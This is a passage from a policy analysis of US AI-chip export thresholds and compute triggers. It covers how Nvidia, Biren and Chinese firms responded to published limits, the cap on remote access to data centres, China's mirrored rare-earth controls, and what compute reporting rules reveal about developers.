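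Like the H20, the MI325X falls under the limit, but AMD launched it in 2024, well over a year before the rule, so it cannot have designed the chip to fit. BIS most likely set the limit by looking up the MI325X's performance and rounding up. A Chinese official who concluded that Washington had found something dangerous about 21,000 TPP would be reading too much into the number.

In 2023 BIS applied its strictest controls to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, with a presumption that it would deny licences for China. In 2026 it was willing to consider licence applications for chips with more than four times that TPP. The figure had moved with the market and with policy, and it is hard to see a stable estimate of harm behind both numbers.

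The conditions attached to the January rule reveal more about what officials feared. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires an exporter to certify that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from chips for the United States. For any given product, the total computing power the exporter ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. BIS explained that it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States in a way that would harm national security. BIS stated this concern about relative position openly, so no one needed to infer it from the threshold.

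Those conditions also make bunching much less attractive. If Nvidia designed a new chip for China with a TPP of 20,990 and sold none in the United States, it could ship none to China, because its allowance is half of its US sales. The rule's summary also limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it, and an applicant must explain any change in a model's specifications since launch. Publishing an exact threshold therefore carried less risk for BIS, because falling below it was no longer enough to get a chip approved.

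BIS also requires applicants to report a chip's interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory packaged with it and its peak power consumption, although it set no limits on these. The testing laboratory must confirm the first two. A chip designer can guess from this list which quantities BIS might cap next, but can't tell what limits to design for. If BIS had collected interconnect and memory figures for the H20, it might have noticed sooner what the 2023 limits missed.

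BIS made one small disclosure to rivals through routine paperwork. Federal agencies have to estimate the burden of their forms, and BIS predicted about 100 more licence applications a year. This was only an estimate, and an application can cover any number of chips, so rivals could learn little from it about how much computing power China would get.

### November 2026: a limit on rented computing

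The remote-access rule capped the total computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese and other listed companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by lawyers at Wiley, traces the gap the rule addressed to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations. BIS confirmed this in 2014.

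In its 2023 rule, BIS wrote that Chinese companies were using data centres outside China that held controlled chips, and it asked cloud providers to comment on possible new regulations. CSET expected the government to address remote access in the following year, but the control arrived three years later. Meanwhile, anyone who read the published documents could see that renting chips was generally lawful and that the US government was unhappy about it. This was probably more valuable than any of the numbers, since it identified an open route and warned that it might close. But many Chinese companies were already using the route, and BIS itself had learned about them from press reports.

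The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. Their combined 16-bit speed is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, so a 90-day training run at 40% of that peak performs:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a quarter of the European compute trigger and a fortieth of the Californian one. Renting 760 H100s for 90 days at $2 an hour, the price Clark assumed in 2024, would cost about $3.3 million. The threshold does not limit how long a customer may run the chips, so a longer run would use more compute in total.

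The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models. The limit restricts training fairly well, because a customer below it would need a long time to train anything near the frontier. It is less effective at restricting the running of models, because a large open model can run on a server or two, each with eight chips, so 760 H100s could run dozens of copies. A reader might infer that officials will tolerate Chinese companies running models on a moderate scale and mainly want to prevent very large operations.

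That inference is plausible, but an outsider can't confirm it from the number alone. For example, 12,000,000 also equals 2,500 times 4,800, the 2023 limit for a single chip. Officials may have wanted to allow 2,500 chips of that power, worked backwards from a training run, or chosen a round number after an argument between departments, and an outsider could invent a neat derivation for each.

Morrison Foerster describes a method of adding up "linked" data centres. The 2023 rule had already applied a similar method on a smaller scale, making exporters add up the chips on a circuit board. In both cases BIS tried to count equipment that works together as one unit, so that a company couldn't avoid the limit just by dividing its equipment into smaller parcels.

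Operators can read the definition of "linked" and separate their sites, but separated sites are harder to use for training one large model, which is a large part of what BIS was trying to prevent. Nvidia's 2022 change, by contrast, satisfied the rule then in force with little loss to its customers. Because the new rule is recent, it is uncertain whether the definition works this way in practice.

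The November rule also applies to changes in use, so operators have to keep checking their use against the threshold. A data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers needs a licence if it later begins to supply Chinese companies above the threshold. Centres that were already supplying such companies have 90 days from the effective date to obtain one. BIS reviews applications case by case.

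### What bunching reveals

Falling just below a limit is evidence that a chip was designed around that limit only if the limit came first. The H20, L20 and L2 meet this condition, but the MI325X doesn't. The A800 and H800 also came after a rule, but they were a third below the interconnect limit, so they show that chips can be designed around a rule without clustering just below its limit. Anyone looking for strategic behaviour should check dates and product histories before measuring how far chips fall below a limit.

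Designing a chip to fall just under the export limit is most naturally described as ordinary compliance. Many drivers travel at 69 miles an hour when the speed limit is 70, and they don't need secret information to do so. An export limit likewise allows companies to sell whatever falls below it. If a permitted chip turns out to be dangerous, the usual fault is that the limit was too high or measured the wrong thing.

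Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by cutting its chips' interconnect bandwidth, but BIS found that the resulting chips were almost as useful for training as the originals. Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule by cutting processing speed to a small fraction of the H100's, and BIS got most of what it wanted. Both rules were equally public, but the 2023 rule worked much better because it used a better measure of performance.

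Publication did cause some harm, because it allowed Nvidia to design each product almost exactly to the limit. A company that knew only that the 2023 limit was somewhere between 2,000 and 3,000 TPP might have stopped at 1,900, and Chinese buyers would have received a chip about 20% slower than the H20. Designers also learned from publication which quantities didn't count. With the H20 this was the more serious harm, because its memory bandwidth, which the rule didn't count, made the chip valuable for a purpose that officials later decided to restrict.

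Keeping the performance limit secret would have concealed much less than it seems. Suppose BIS had not published the 2,400 limit, but had approved the H20 at 2,368 and refused a version at 2,500. Nvidia would then know the limit to within 6%. Its Chinese customers could learn from the H20's specifications that the limit was at least 2,368. A rival state could learn the same, because product catalogues publicly show what a government has allowed.

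Smugglers have even less use for the exact figure, because they need buyers and false paperwork whether the limit is 4,800 or 5,000. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Some of that gap has innocent causes, since China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a great deal of computing power reached China in chips well above the published limits.

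### The exporter's reply

Exporters object to hidden limits for the simpler reason that they cannot comply with a limit they don't know. A company has to know before shipping a product whether it needs a licence, and a chip designer has to know much earlier. The government can hardly punish either for exceeding a limit it has refused to disclose.

The comments on the 2022 rule show that a public limit can still cause trouble when it is unclear. Companies told BIS that there were several ways to calculate the performance figure and that its instructions gave inconsistent answers. BIS agreed, replaced the old measure with TPP, and wrote more precise instructions. One commenter warned that businesses without specialist knowledge would either break the rule unknowingly or block legitimate trade out of caution. BIS rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could understand its controls,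 but it did simplify the text.

Many of the people who have to apply these limits don't work for the company that designed the chip. Foundries, the factories that make chips for other firms, must avoid producing controlled chips for Chinese designers. According to CSET, they lack the technology to check a design file for TPP and density, so they depend mostly on what the customer tells them. BIS therefore gave them a rougher warning sign in 2023. If a customer's product will contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry must investigate further. Publishing this threshold shows evaders where scrutiny begins, but foundry staff in several countries need to know it to apply it.

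The strongest alternative to a visible limit would be to require a licence for every data-centre chip and keep the standard for approval private. Exporters could comply because they would know they always had to apply. But governments would need more staff, approvals would take longer, and companies would lose sales of chips that nobody considers dangerous. The notification tier of 2023 was a milder version of this arrangement, and Nvidia appears to have halved the speed of its best China chip to stay out of it. A government that wanted to restrain exports might regard that as a success. A company would object, with some justification, that it had given up lawful business because officials wouldn't tell it how they would decide.

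A government can also share information with companies without making it public. BIS consulted its industry advisory committees before the 2022 rule and wrote that it worked with them extensively on the 2023 limits, so some companies may have understood the government's thinking before the public did. One commenter asked BIS to publish the policy reasons for its existing chip controls, or at least share them with those committees, arguing that industry could not give useful advice without knowing what the controls were for. BIS replied that the request was somewhat outside the scope of the rule, so the commenter still could not tell whether the number, which was public by then, was the right one.

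## How Chinese firms and authorities have used published US thresholds

### Redesigning chips in 2022

Like Nvidia, the Chinese start-up Biren and the technology group Alibaba were changing their chip designs to get under the October 2022 limits, according to TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022), which summarises a Financial Times report based on six sources. Biren relied on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC to make its BR100 AI chip. TSMC uses American technology, so US export rules apply to what it makes for Chinese customers. Biren lowered the BR100's transfer rate from 640 GB/s to 576 GB/s, below the limit of 600 GB/s.

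SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* explains where the missing 64 GB/s went. The chip had eight links to other Biren chips, carrying 64 GB/s each, and a separate 128 GB/s connection of a standard type. Biren cut the eight links to seven:

(8 × 64) + 128 = 640 GB/s

(7 × 64) + 128 = 576 GB/s

Like Nvidia, Biren needed to stay under only one of the rule's two limits. By SemiAnalysis' figures, the BR100 performs 2,048 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 16,400. Biren would have had to cut the chip's speed by more than 70% to get under the processing limit of 4,800. It dropped one link instead, which reduced the external bandwidth by 10%.

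The Chinese company Biren benefited from seeing the exact threshold. If it had known only that its chip was too powerful for TSMC to make, it might have cut the chip's performance far more than it needed to, or abandoned the design.

TSMC still suspended work for Biren because it was unsure whether the chips complied. Biren knew the threshold but could not be certain how it would be applied either. One of its engineers told the Financial Times that there were several ways to calculate the transfer rate. SemiAnalysis found a bigger ambiguity, which was that the rule did not specify whether the limit applied to each die or to the finished package. The BR100 consists of two dies joined inside one package by an 896 GB/s connection, so it was well over the limit if the limit applied to each die. SemiAnalysis also pointed out that the US government had no way to confirm that Biren had disabled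 the eighth link.

A year later BIS dropped the interconnect limit, and a chip with a score of 16,400 needed a licence however many links it had. BIS also gave foundries the warning sign based on transistor counts so they would look harder at suspicious orders. Those checks did not catch everything. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* recounts that in 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found TSMC components in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip that TSMC was not supposed to help make. Huawei had got around the ban through third parties. An exact performance limit is much less useful to a company that hides its identity than to one that orders under its own name, as Biren did.

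In October 2025 China put TechInsights, one of the few outsiders able to check what is inside a Chinese chip, on its Unreliable Entity List. The listing bars the firm from trade with China and bars Chinese organisations from giving it data. Whatever the motive, these restrictions make it harder for TechInsights to analyse Chinese chips.

*美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule tightened the licensing review for both foundries and the companies that package finished chips. Four years earlier, SemiAnalysis had warned that Chinese firms could buy the BR104, a single-die version of the BR100 that appeared to be permitted, take the packages apart and build BR100s from the pieces.

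### Buying and renting before the rules changed

In early 2025, Chinese technology companies expected the US government to restrict the H20, the Nvidia chip that fell just under the 2023 limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent rushed to order about $16 billion worth, according to an April 11 letter to the Commerce Department from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025). ARI took that figure from the news site The Information and put the order at more than a million chips. ARI wanted the H20 banned, so it had a reason to stress the size of the rush, and Nvidia may not have delivered all the chips ordered.

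The published limits contributed to this only indirectly, by letting Nvidia sell the H20 without an American licence. Nvidia's customers hurried because of the prospect of a new restriction, which had no published number. ARI mentions that the administration had earlier said it intended to restrict the chip. If BIS had kept the 2023 limits secret, Chinese companies would still have seen the H20 on sale and heard officials talk about stopping its sale.

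ARI's requests conflicted. It asked BIS to act fast enough to stop the rush orders, but also to set a clear timeline for industry to comply, which would have given buyers advance notice.

Chinese firms also got computing power by renting it abroad before the rules covered renting. Huxiu's essay *中国AI大迁徙* ("China's Great AI Migration", 2026) describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 80 terabytes of data on 60 hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips there. At eight chips a server, that is about 2,400 chips, around three times what the November 2026 threshold would allow if they were H100s. Later, companies mostly worked over the network instead of flying. The essay cites an estimate that Chinese firms had access to the equivalent of about one million H100s abroad, three-quarters of them in South-East Asia.

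Chinese companies did not need a threshold to find this route, since the law allowed it and data-centre operators wanted the business. The rule that closed it set a numerical limit for each site, so in theory a company could now spread its work over many sites that each stay below the limit. To keep one million H100s' worth of computing this way, Chinese firms would need about 1,300 unconnected data centres, each supplying the full permitted amount.

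The first reported responses were to pull back. Huxiu relays reports that the AI developer Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease of Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia and that lenders froze loans to some South-East Asian projects. The lease was presumably so far above the threshold that Moonshot would have given it up even if BIS had set the threshold twice as high.

### How China read the November 2026 rule

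Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) carries an English version of the Commerce Ministry's November 17 warning of countermeasures. The ministry accused the United States of stretching national security, abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade. It also complained that the rule departed from a consensus between the two presidents. The ministry asked for consultation but did not mention the 12,000,000 limit or dispute how BIS had arrived at it.

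The ministry had used much the same language five months earlier, after BIS issued guidance on May 31 that contained no new threshold. The guidance said exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that the ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and disrupting the semiconductor supply chain, while trade lawyers considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction.

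Chinese journalists paid more attention to the number. Within a day, the business magazine Caixin had converted the limit into about 750 H200s. Caixin's *美国限制GPU出口东南亚和巴西 中企海外租用算力之路阻断* (2026) described this as far too few for models that need clusters of ten thousand chips, comparing it to a cup of water thrown on a burning cartload of wood. Eastmoney's *美国收紧海外先进算力访问 如何影响中国AI公司？* (2026) took its conversion from the American bank Morgan Stanley.

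Huxiu's legal commentary *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026) explains to investors in South-East Asian data centres which sites BIS may count as linked, and notes that copying data between sites can also link them. It lists the penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison and, for each violation, a fine of up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. It also predicts that lenders will reassess loans to data centres with tenants such as ByteDance and Tencent.

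Analysts quoted in Chinese state media were fairly calm. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last "for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. Xiang thought China could still match or beat the United States at making practical AI affordable. Another analyst, Ma Jihua, expected companies that had planned to run models on H200s to move to domestic chips sooner. These predictions are about losing access to chips and would be the same if the threshold were 10,000,000 or 15,000,000.

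### Did the American lists set China's priorities?

Concern about published lists is reasonable, because a control list is an official judgement, informed by intelligence, about which inputs matter most. When BIS singled out interconnect in 2022 and memory bandwidth in 2026, it pointed to two things that China might want to improve. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. A Chinese official with no engineering background, choosing between requests for research money, could reasonably fund whatever Washington had just restricted.

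AI chip designers usually already know their chips' weaknesses. Biren, for example, knew that chips have to communicate quickly before BIS published the interconnect limit. It had already given the BR100 eight external links and a very fast connection between its two dies, and an employee had discussed the company's plans for using all eight links.

Huxiu's *中国不能把自己的AI产业建成英伟达的海外客户* (November 2026), which argues that China must not turn its AI industry into an overseas customer of Nvidia, warns against comparing chips by peak speed alone. It lists communication between chips and memory bandwidth, both of which BIS has used as limits, along with compilers, libraries of basic software routines, and the ability to restart a large cluster quickly after a fault. The American performance caps do not measure the last three, so the writer could not have learned of them from the caps, but could have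 learned of them from ordinary experience of training models on domestic chips.

Xiang named the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, as a remaining bottleneck. The United States and its allies have restricted those machines for years. Chinese foundries more likely noticed the shortage when they tried to make advanced chips without the machines than by reading the list of restrictions.

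Official behaviour is harder to interpret, and the clearest example has little to do with any technical parameter. In October 2025 Geopolitechs relayed a Financial Times report that Chinese customs officers had begun strict inspections of chip shipments at major ports to check that companies had followed regulators' guidance to stop ordering Nvidia's China-specific chips. Six months earlier, Chinese companies had been rushing to buy such chips. US limits had determined which chips Nvidia could offer in China, and Beijing then decided that Chinese companies should not buy them.

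Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes this policy as forgoing American chips to drive self-reliance. It estimates that if Washington enforced its controls strictly and withdrew licences for the H200, installed computing power in the United States would go from six times what Chinese firms can use to twelve times in 2027. By 2030 the ratio could be 17 or 5, depending mainly on how fast China expands its own chip production. A gap that large gives the Chinese government a strong reason to fund domestic chips, and it would have the same reason if BIS had never published a performance figure.

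Domestic substitution was well under way before the November rule. According to the Huxiu essay on migration, DeepSeek kept its training inside China and ran the later stages of training for V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, plans 800 megawatts of data centres, with the first 120 due within a year. These projects respond to the loss of foreign chips, or the fear of it. The American lists may have had a small influence on spending, perhaps by helping one ministry win an argument with another, but the case that Chinese engineers already knew their bottlenecks looks considerably stronger.

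### Borrowed lines in the rare-earth controls

Chinese regulators have more visibly used American rules as models for their own. On October 9, 2025, the Commerce Ministry announced controls on products that contain certain Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and chipmaking equipment. Article 4 of *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* requires case-by-case approval of exports for developing or producing logic chips at 14 nanometres or smaller and memory chips with 256 or more layers. It also covers the equipment and materials for making such chips, and research on AI with potential military uses.

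Geopolitechs calls these descriptions "almost identical" to the core of the BIS controls, and Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more* also notes a similarity. The categories are alike, but the numbers match less well. BIS's 2022 controls on chipmaking used 16 or 14 nanometres for logic chips, close to the Chinese figure, but 128 layers for flash memory, half the Chinese figure. China also claimed authority over foreign products if Chinese rare earths make up as little as 0.1% of their value, while the usual American thresholds for foreign products with controlled American content are 10% or 25%. MOFCOM seems to have borrowed the structure and chosen its own values.

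The US threshold that China copied most closely was for ownership. On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its restrictions on listed companies to any subsidiary in which they own at least 50%. About an hour later, according to Geopolitechs, MOFCOM called the rule "extremely egregious". On October 9 it adopted its own 50% rule, which Mayer Brown (2025) describes as mirroring the American one.

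China might well have imposed these controls without ever seeing the American text. The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin described them as retaliation for the 50% rule, and China had created the legal basis for controlling foreign-made goods a year earlier. Its chip experts also knew without BIS that 14 nanometres was an important generation. The published American rules did, however, give Beijing tested legal language and a ready answer to American objections.

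Keeping the rules unpublished would not have prevented the copying. In April 2025 the Chinese government reportedly sent letters telling South Korean manufacturers not to supply US military contractors with equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths. Geopolitechs compares these letters to the "is informed" letters that the US Commerce Department uses to privately impose licence requirements on a company.

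So far Beijing has used the mirrored thresholds more for bargaining than for sorting exports. It suspended them as part of a deal between the US and Chinese presidents, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports a two-month extension of the suspension, announced on November 9. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists Notice 61 among the six notices covered.

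### A safety framework that crossed the Pacific

Chinese researchers have also borrowed from the thresholds that American AI companies set for themselves, which in this case probably makes both countries safer. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" as an early warning before an AI system reaches a dangerous "red line". Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and those above it would need stricter safeguards. The paper presents the idea as a way to complement and extend existing policies such as Anthropic's.

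Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, turned this into a full framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the framework. One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents, which is similar in intent to the American companies' wording about helping novices. The framework prescribes WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two public sets of test questions developed in the United States, to measure how close a model is to the red line. A company that kept both its threshold and its tests private would have given the Shanghai researchers much less to work with.

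They did not copy everything. The laboratory's first assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), examined seven areas of risk, including persuasion and manipulation, which is not among the dangers that Western frameworks most often cover. Most of the models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none crossed a red line in any area, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment the following February under the same title.

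The framework also had to change to suit Chinese developers, many of whom release open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify. A company that runs its model on its own servers can still monitor users and withdraw access as the model becomes more capable. An open-weight developer can do neither once the model is released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the red and yellow lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework but argues that developers of open models should therefore act at lower capability levels. Concordia wrote this version with Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models.

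Graded warning levels are common in risk management, so Chinese researchers would probably have developed something similar without Anthropic. Publication got them there sooner and gave the two countries comparable categories. American companies seem to have lost nothing, because the Shanghai researchers borrowed a method for deciding when to be careful, and nothing in it would help them build a stronger model.

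It is less certain whether the framework changes what Chinese companies release. Z.AI helped write it, which is a better sign than a research institute's recommendation would be, but Tse and colleagues say they offer no definitive answers about the trade-off between openness and safety. Concordia does provide some public monitoring. It launched a new version of its risk-monitoring platform in July 2026, and its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in August that several models had crossed a key threshold.

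## Training-compute triggers and what they disclose about developers

A training-compute trigger makes a developer tell a government something about a training run, and sometimes the public learns of it too. Many developers keep their training compute private. An export cap on chips reveals almost nothing about the products it covers, because Nvidia already advertises how fast its chips are.

### Five triggers compared

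| Trigger | Who learns, and when | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission, within two weeks of the model crossing the line or the developer learning that it will | A list of models with systemic risk |
| Executive Order 14110, 10^26 operations (revoked January 2025) | The federal government, on a continuing basis, including about planned training | Nothing |
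| California's SB 53, 10^26 operations | No notice of crossing; the state emergency office hears of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | A transparency report with each new frontier model; a safety framework from large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, 10^26 operations (effective January 1, 2027) | The state, when large developers register, and within 72 hours of a critical safety incident | A safety framework from large developers |
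| Export control on model weights, 10^26 operations (rescinded November 2026) | BIS, when a developer applied for a licence | Nothing about individual applicants |

The European trigger applies to individual models. Developers allocate computing power long before a training run ends, so they often know early that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can hear about it months before customers do. The Commission must publish its list of models with systemic risk, but it may protect business secrets, which presumably lets it leave out unannounced models.

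California has no equivalent notice, so a developer does not have to tell the state that a model has passed 10^26 operations, or publish the figure. Outsiders can infer that a developer is covered only from the documents the law then requires it to publish. Both state laws reserve their heaviest duties for "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. If competitors learn that a private company is in that group, they learn that its revenue passed that amount, as well as something about its training.

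Developers owed the most information under Executive Order 14110, which required them to report their training plans, security measures, safety test results, and who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). In September 2024, BIS proposed collecting these reports every quarter. The order's main threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found no known model above that level at the end of December 2024, and about 20 that appeared to be above 10^25. President Trump revoked the order a few weeks later, so as far as outsiders could tell, no model reached the main threshold while the order was in force.

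The export control on model weights was even shorter-lived. It appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), with compliance due from May 15, 2025. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced that same month that it would not enforce the framework, and formally removed the weight control in the November 2026 rule. The control therefore cannot have revealed much about developers.

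The 10^26 threshold revealed more about the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which explained why it had chosen that number. BIS said that weights of models trained with less compute were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have been ineffective. It added that these smaller models had "shown concerning capabilities" and that government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities significantly easier. This explanation, published alongside the threshold, showed that 10^26 was not the point where Washington thought danger began.

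The control also had a minimum compute threshold that would have changed over time. It exempted any closed model trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best open-weight model, as judged by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. BIS planned to publish guidance on this threshold, which would have given foreign developers an official American estimate of how good the best open models were. They could also have got a fair estimate from public benchmarks.

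Federal policy has since become less revealing about training compute. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, August 2026) reported that the government's new review of frontier models was meant to be voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish its framework. A competitor who hears that a model went through this review cannot infer how much compute it was trained with. Controls on named models don't disclose training compute either. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) identified the models concerned as Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which told rivals which products the government had worried about.

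### From legal status to a training run

Suppose a company wants to know how much compute went into a rival's best model. Outsiders estimate 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and they could be wrong by a factor of three either way, so the true figure is between about 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. The company could then reason as follows:

1. The model appears on the European list. This adds nothing, because the whole range was already above 10^25. The Commission can also designate models below the line, so a listing doesn't even prove that a model crossed it.
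2. The rival publishes a transparency report for the model and cites California's law. The model must have used more than 10^26 operations, which narrows the range to between 1.0 and 1.5 × 10^26. If the company had spread its belief evenly over the original range on a logarithmic scale, it would have given this only an 18% chance.
3. From the model's price and speed, the company guesses that it uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Dividing the compute by six times that number gives 83 to 125 trillion training tokens, if nearly all the compute went into ordinary training on text.
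4. At the price Clark calculated in 2024, the run would have cost roughly $100 million to $160 million.

Learning whether the model is above California's trigger gives this company about 0.7 bits of information on average, and learning whether it is above Europe's gives it none. The gain depends on where the trigger falls relative to what outsiders already believe. A trigger at 5 × 10^25 would split their range in half and reveal a full bit.

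The second step is also the weakest. Several companies published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and a developer may release the same kind of report with every model, whatever its size. In that case, a report doesn't indicate that the model crossed 10^26. A company that wants to hide which of its models crossed the threshold can therefore publish reports for the smaller ones too.

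The compute figures behind a developer's legal status may also be wrong. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the European and American regimes relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. A competitor who infers a rival's training compute from its legal status is therefore relying on the rival's own unverified figure.

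### What outsiders already estimate

A good deal of information about developers is public besides their regulatory status. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the series in which Erben and colleagues' study appeared, describes two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the number of model parameters and training tokens, and the other uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

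The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, for anyone to try both. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, the chip that Nvidia had designed around the 2022 export limits. At the H800's 16-bit speed of roughly 990 trillion operations per second, and with the 40% utilisation that Clark assumed, this gives:

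2.8 million × 3,600 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The two results differ by about a fifth, and both are well below the European threshold. A competitor could not have learned this much from any official notice.

Most developers disclose less. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) could name only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that its developer had officially reported to be above 10^25 FLOP. For GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, they relied on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and computing. Epoch looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model it already placed above 10^25. For Chinese models, it used China-focused leaderboards and looked for models that outscored those just under the threshold. It then estimated each candidate's compute, using benchmark scores where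 the developer had disclosed too little.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to compute when a developer trains unusually efficiently. DeepSeek's V3 matched or beat the original GPT-4 on many tests with a small fraction of its estimated compute. If DeepSeek had kept its figures private, an outsider using scores alone could easily have estimated V3's training compute at more than 10^25 FLOP. A reliable official statement that V3 was below that threshold would then have been valuable to competitors, because they could have inferred that someone had found a way to train a strong model with much less compute.

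A strong model's absence from the European list could reveal more than its presence. Rivals would learn that a method existed for training a strong model below the compute threshold and that it was worth looking for, though they would not learn the method itself. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. Rivals could draw this conclusion only if they trusted the list to be complete, and they could not trust it if the Commission left out models to protect business secrets.

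The company best placed to know a developer's training compute may be the cloud provider that rents it chips, and that provider may also be a competitor. Cloud companies record their customers' chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing, as Ansari points out, and several of them build their own AI models. Contracts may stop them from passing this information to their own researchers.

The main thing a regulator knows that outsiders don't is when a model is coming. Epoch can only test released models, whereas a developer may have to notify the Commission during training. If that notice leaked, a competitor would learn that a large model was coming, perhaps early enough to change its own release date. The breach of confidentiality would cause this harm, and publishing the 10^25 figure would contribute little to it.

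### Do developers stop just below the line?

Nvidia's H20, L20 and L2 each fell within 4% of an export limit. AI developers could similarly plan training runs to land near a compute threshold, since they set a compute budget before training begins. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, argues that a FLOP threshold encourages developers to get under it without necessarily making their models less dangerous.

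To test for bunching, a researcher would group models by the logarithm of their training compute, for instance in bins 0.1 wide, which each span about a 26% increase in compute. The researcher would then fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins nearest to 10^25 and 10^26, and compare the curve's predictions for those bins with the actual counts. Bunching would appear as more models than predicted just below a threshold and fewer just above it. To check that the pattern came from the law, the researcher would repeat the test on models released before the threshold existed, and at values with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10^24.

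Nobody seems to have published such a test, and the available data could hardly support one. If the 20 or so models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 were spread evenly up to 5 × 10^25, each bin would hold about three. Even an empty bin just above the line would appear by chance about 6% of the time. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two also moves a model three bins. With errors that large, nobody could distinguish a developer that stopped 2% short of the line from one that went 50% over.

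The anecdotal evidence is weak too. Epoch AI describes two models, Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B, as trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. But by the usual formula Llama-3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below that. Meta released it in April 2024, before the Act came into force. Meta also did not keep all its models below the threshold. Three months later it released a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama, which it reported training with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

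Even a clear cluster of models below a threshold would have other possible causes:

- More efficient training can leave a model below a line that its developer never considered. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reports that DeepSeek's success led EU policymakers to consider updating the compute threshold.
- Developers may move compute from training to inference, meaning the running of the finished model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes this as a growing shift.
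- A line can lie beyond what anyone has yet trained, as 10^26 apparently did at the end of 2024.
- Chip shortages and export controls limit what some developers can train, particularly in China.
- The data may be lopsided. Epoch AI counts only notable models whose compute it can estimate, and it warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, the real number of models could easily be four times higher than its projections. Missing models below a line would hide bunching.

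Epoch's use of benchmark scores may also bias its compute estimates. If researchers estimate a model's compute by comparing its scores with those of a few reference models near 10^25, the estimates may cluster around 10^25 too.

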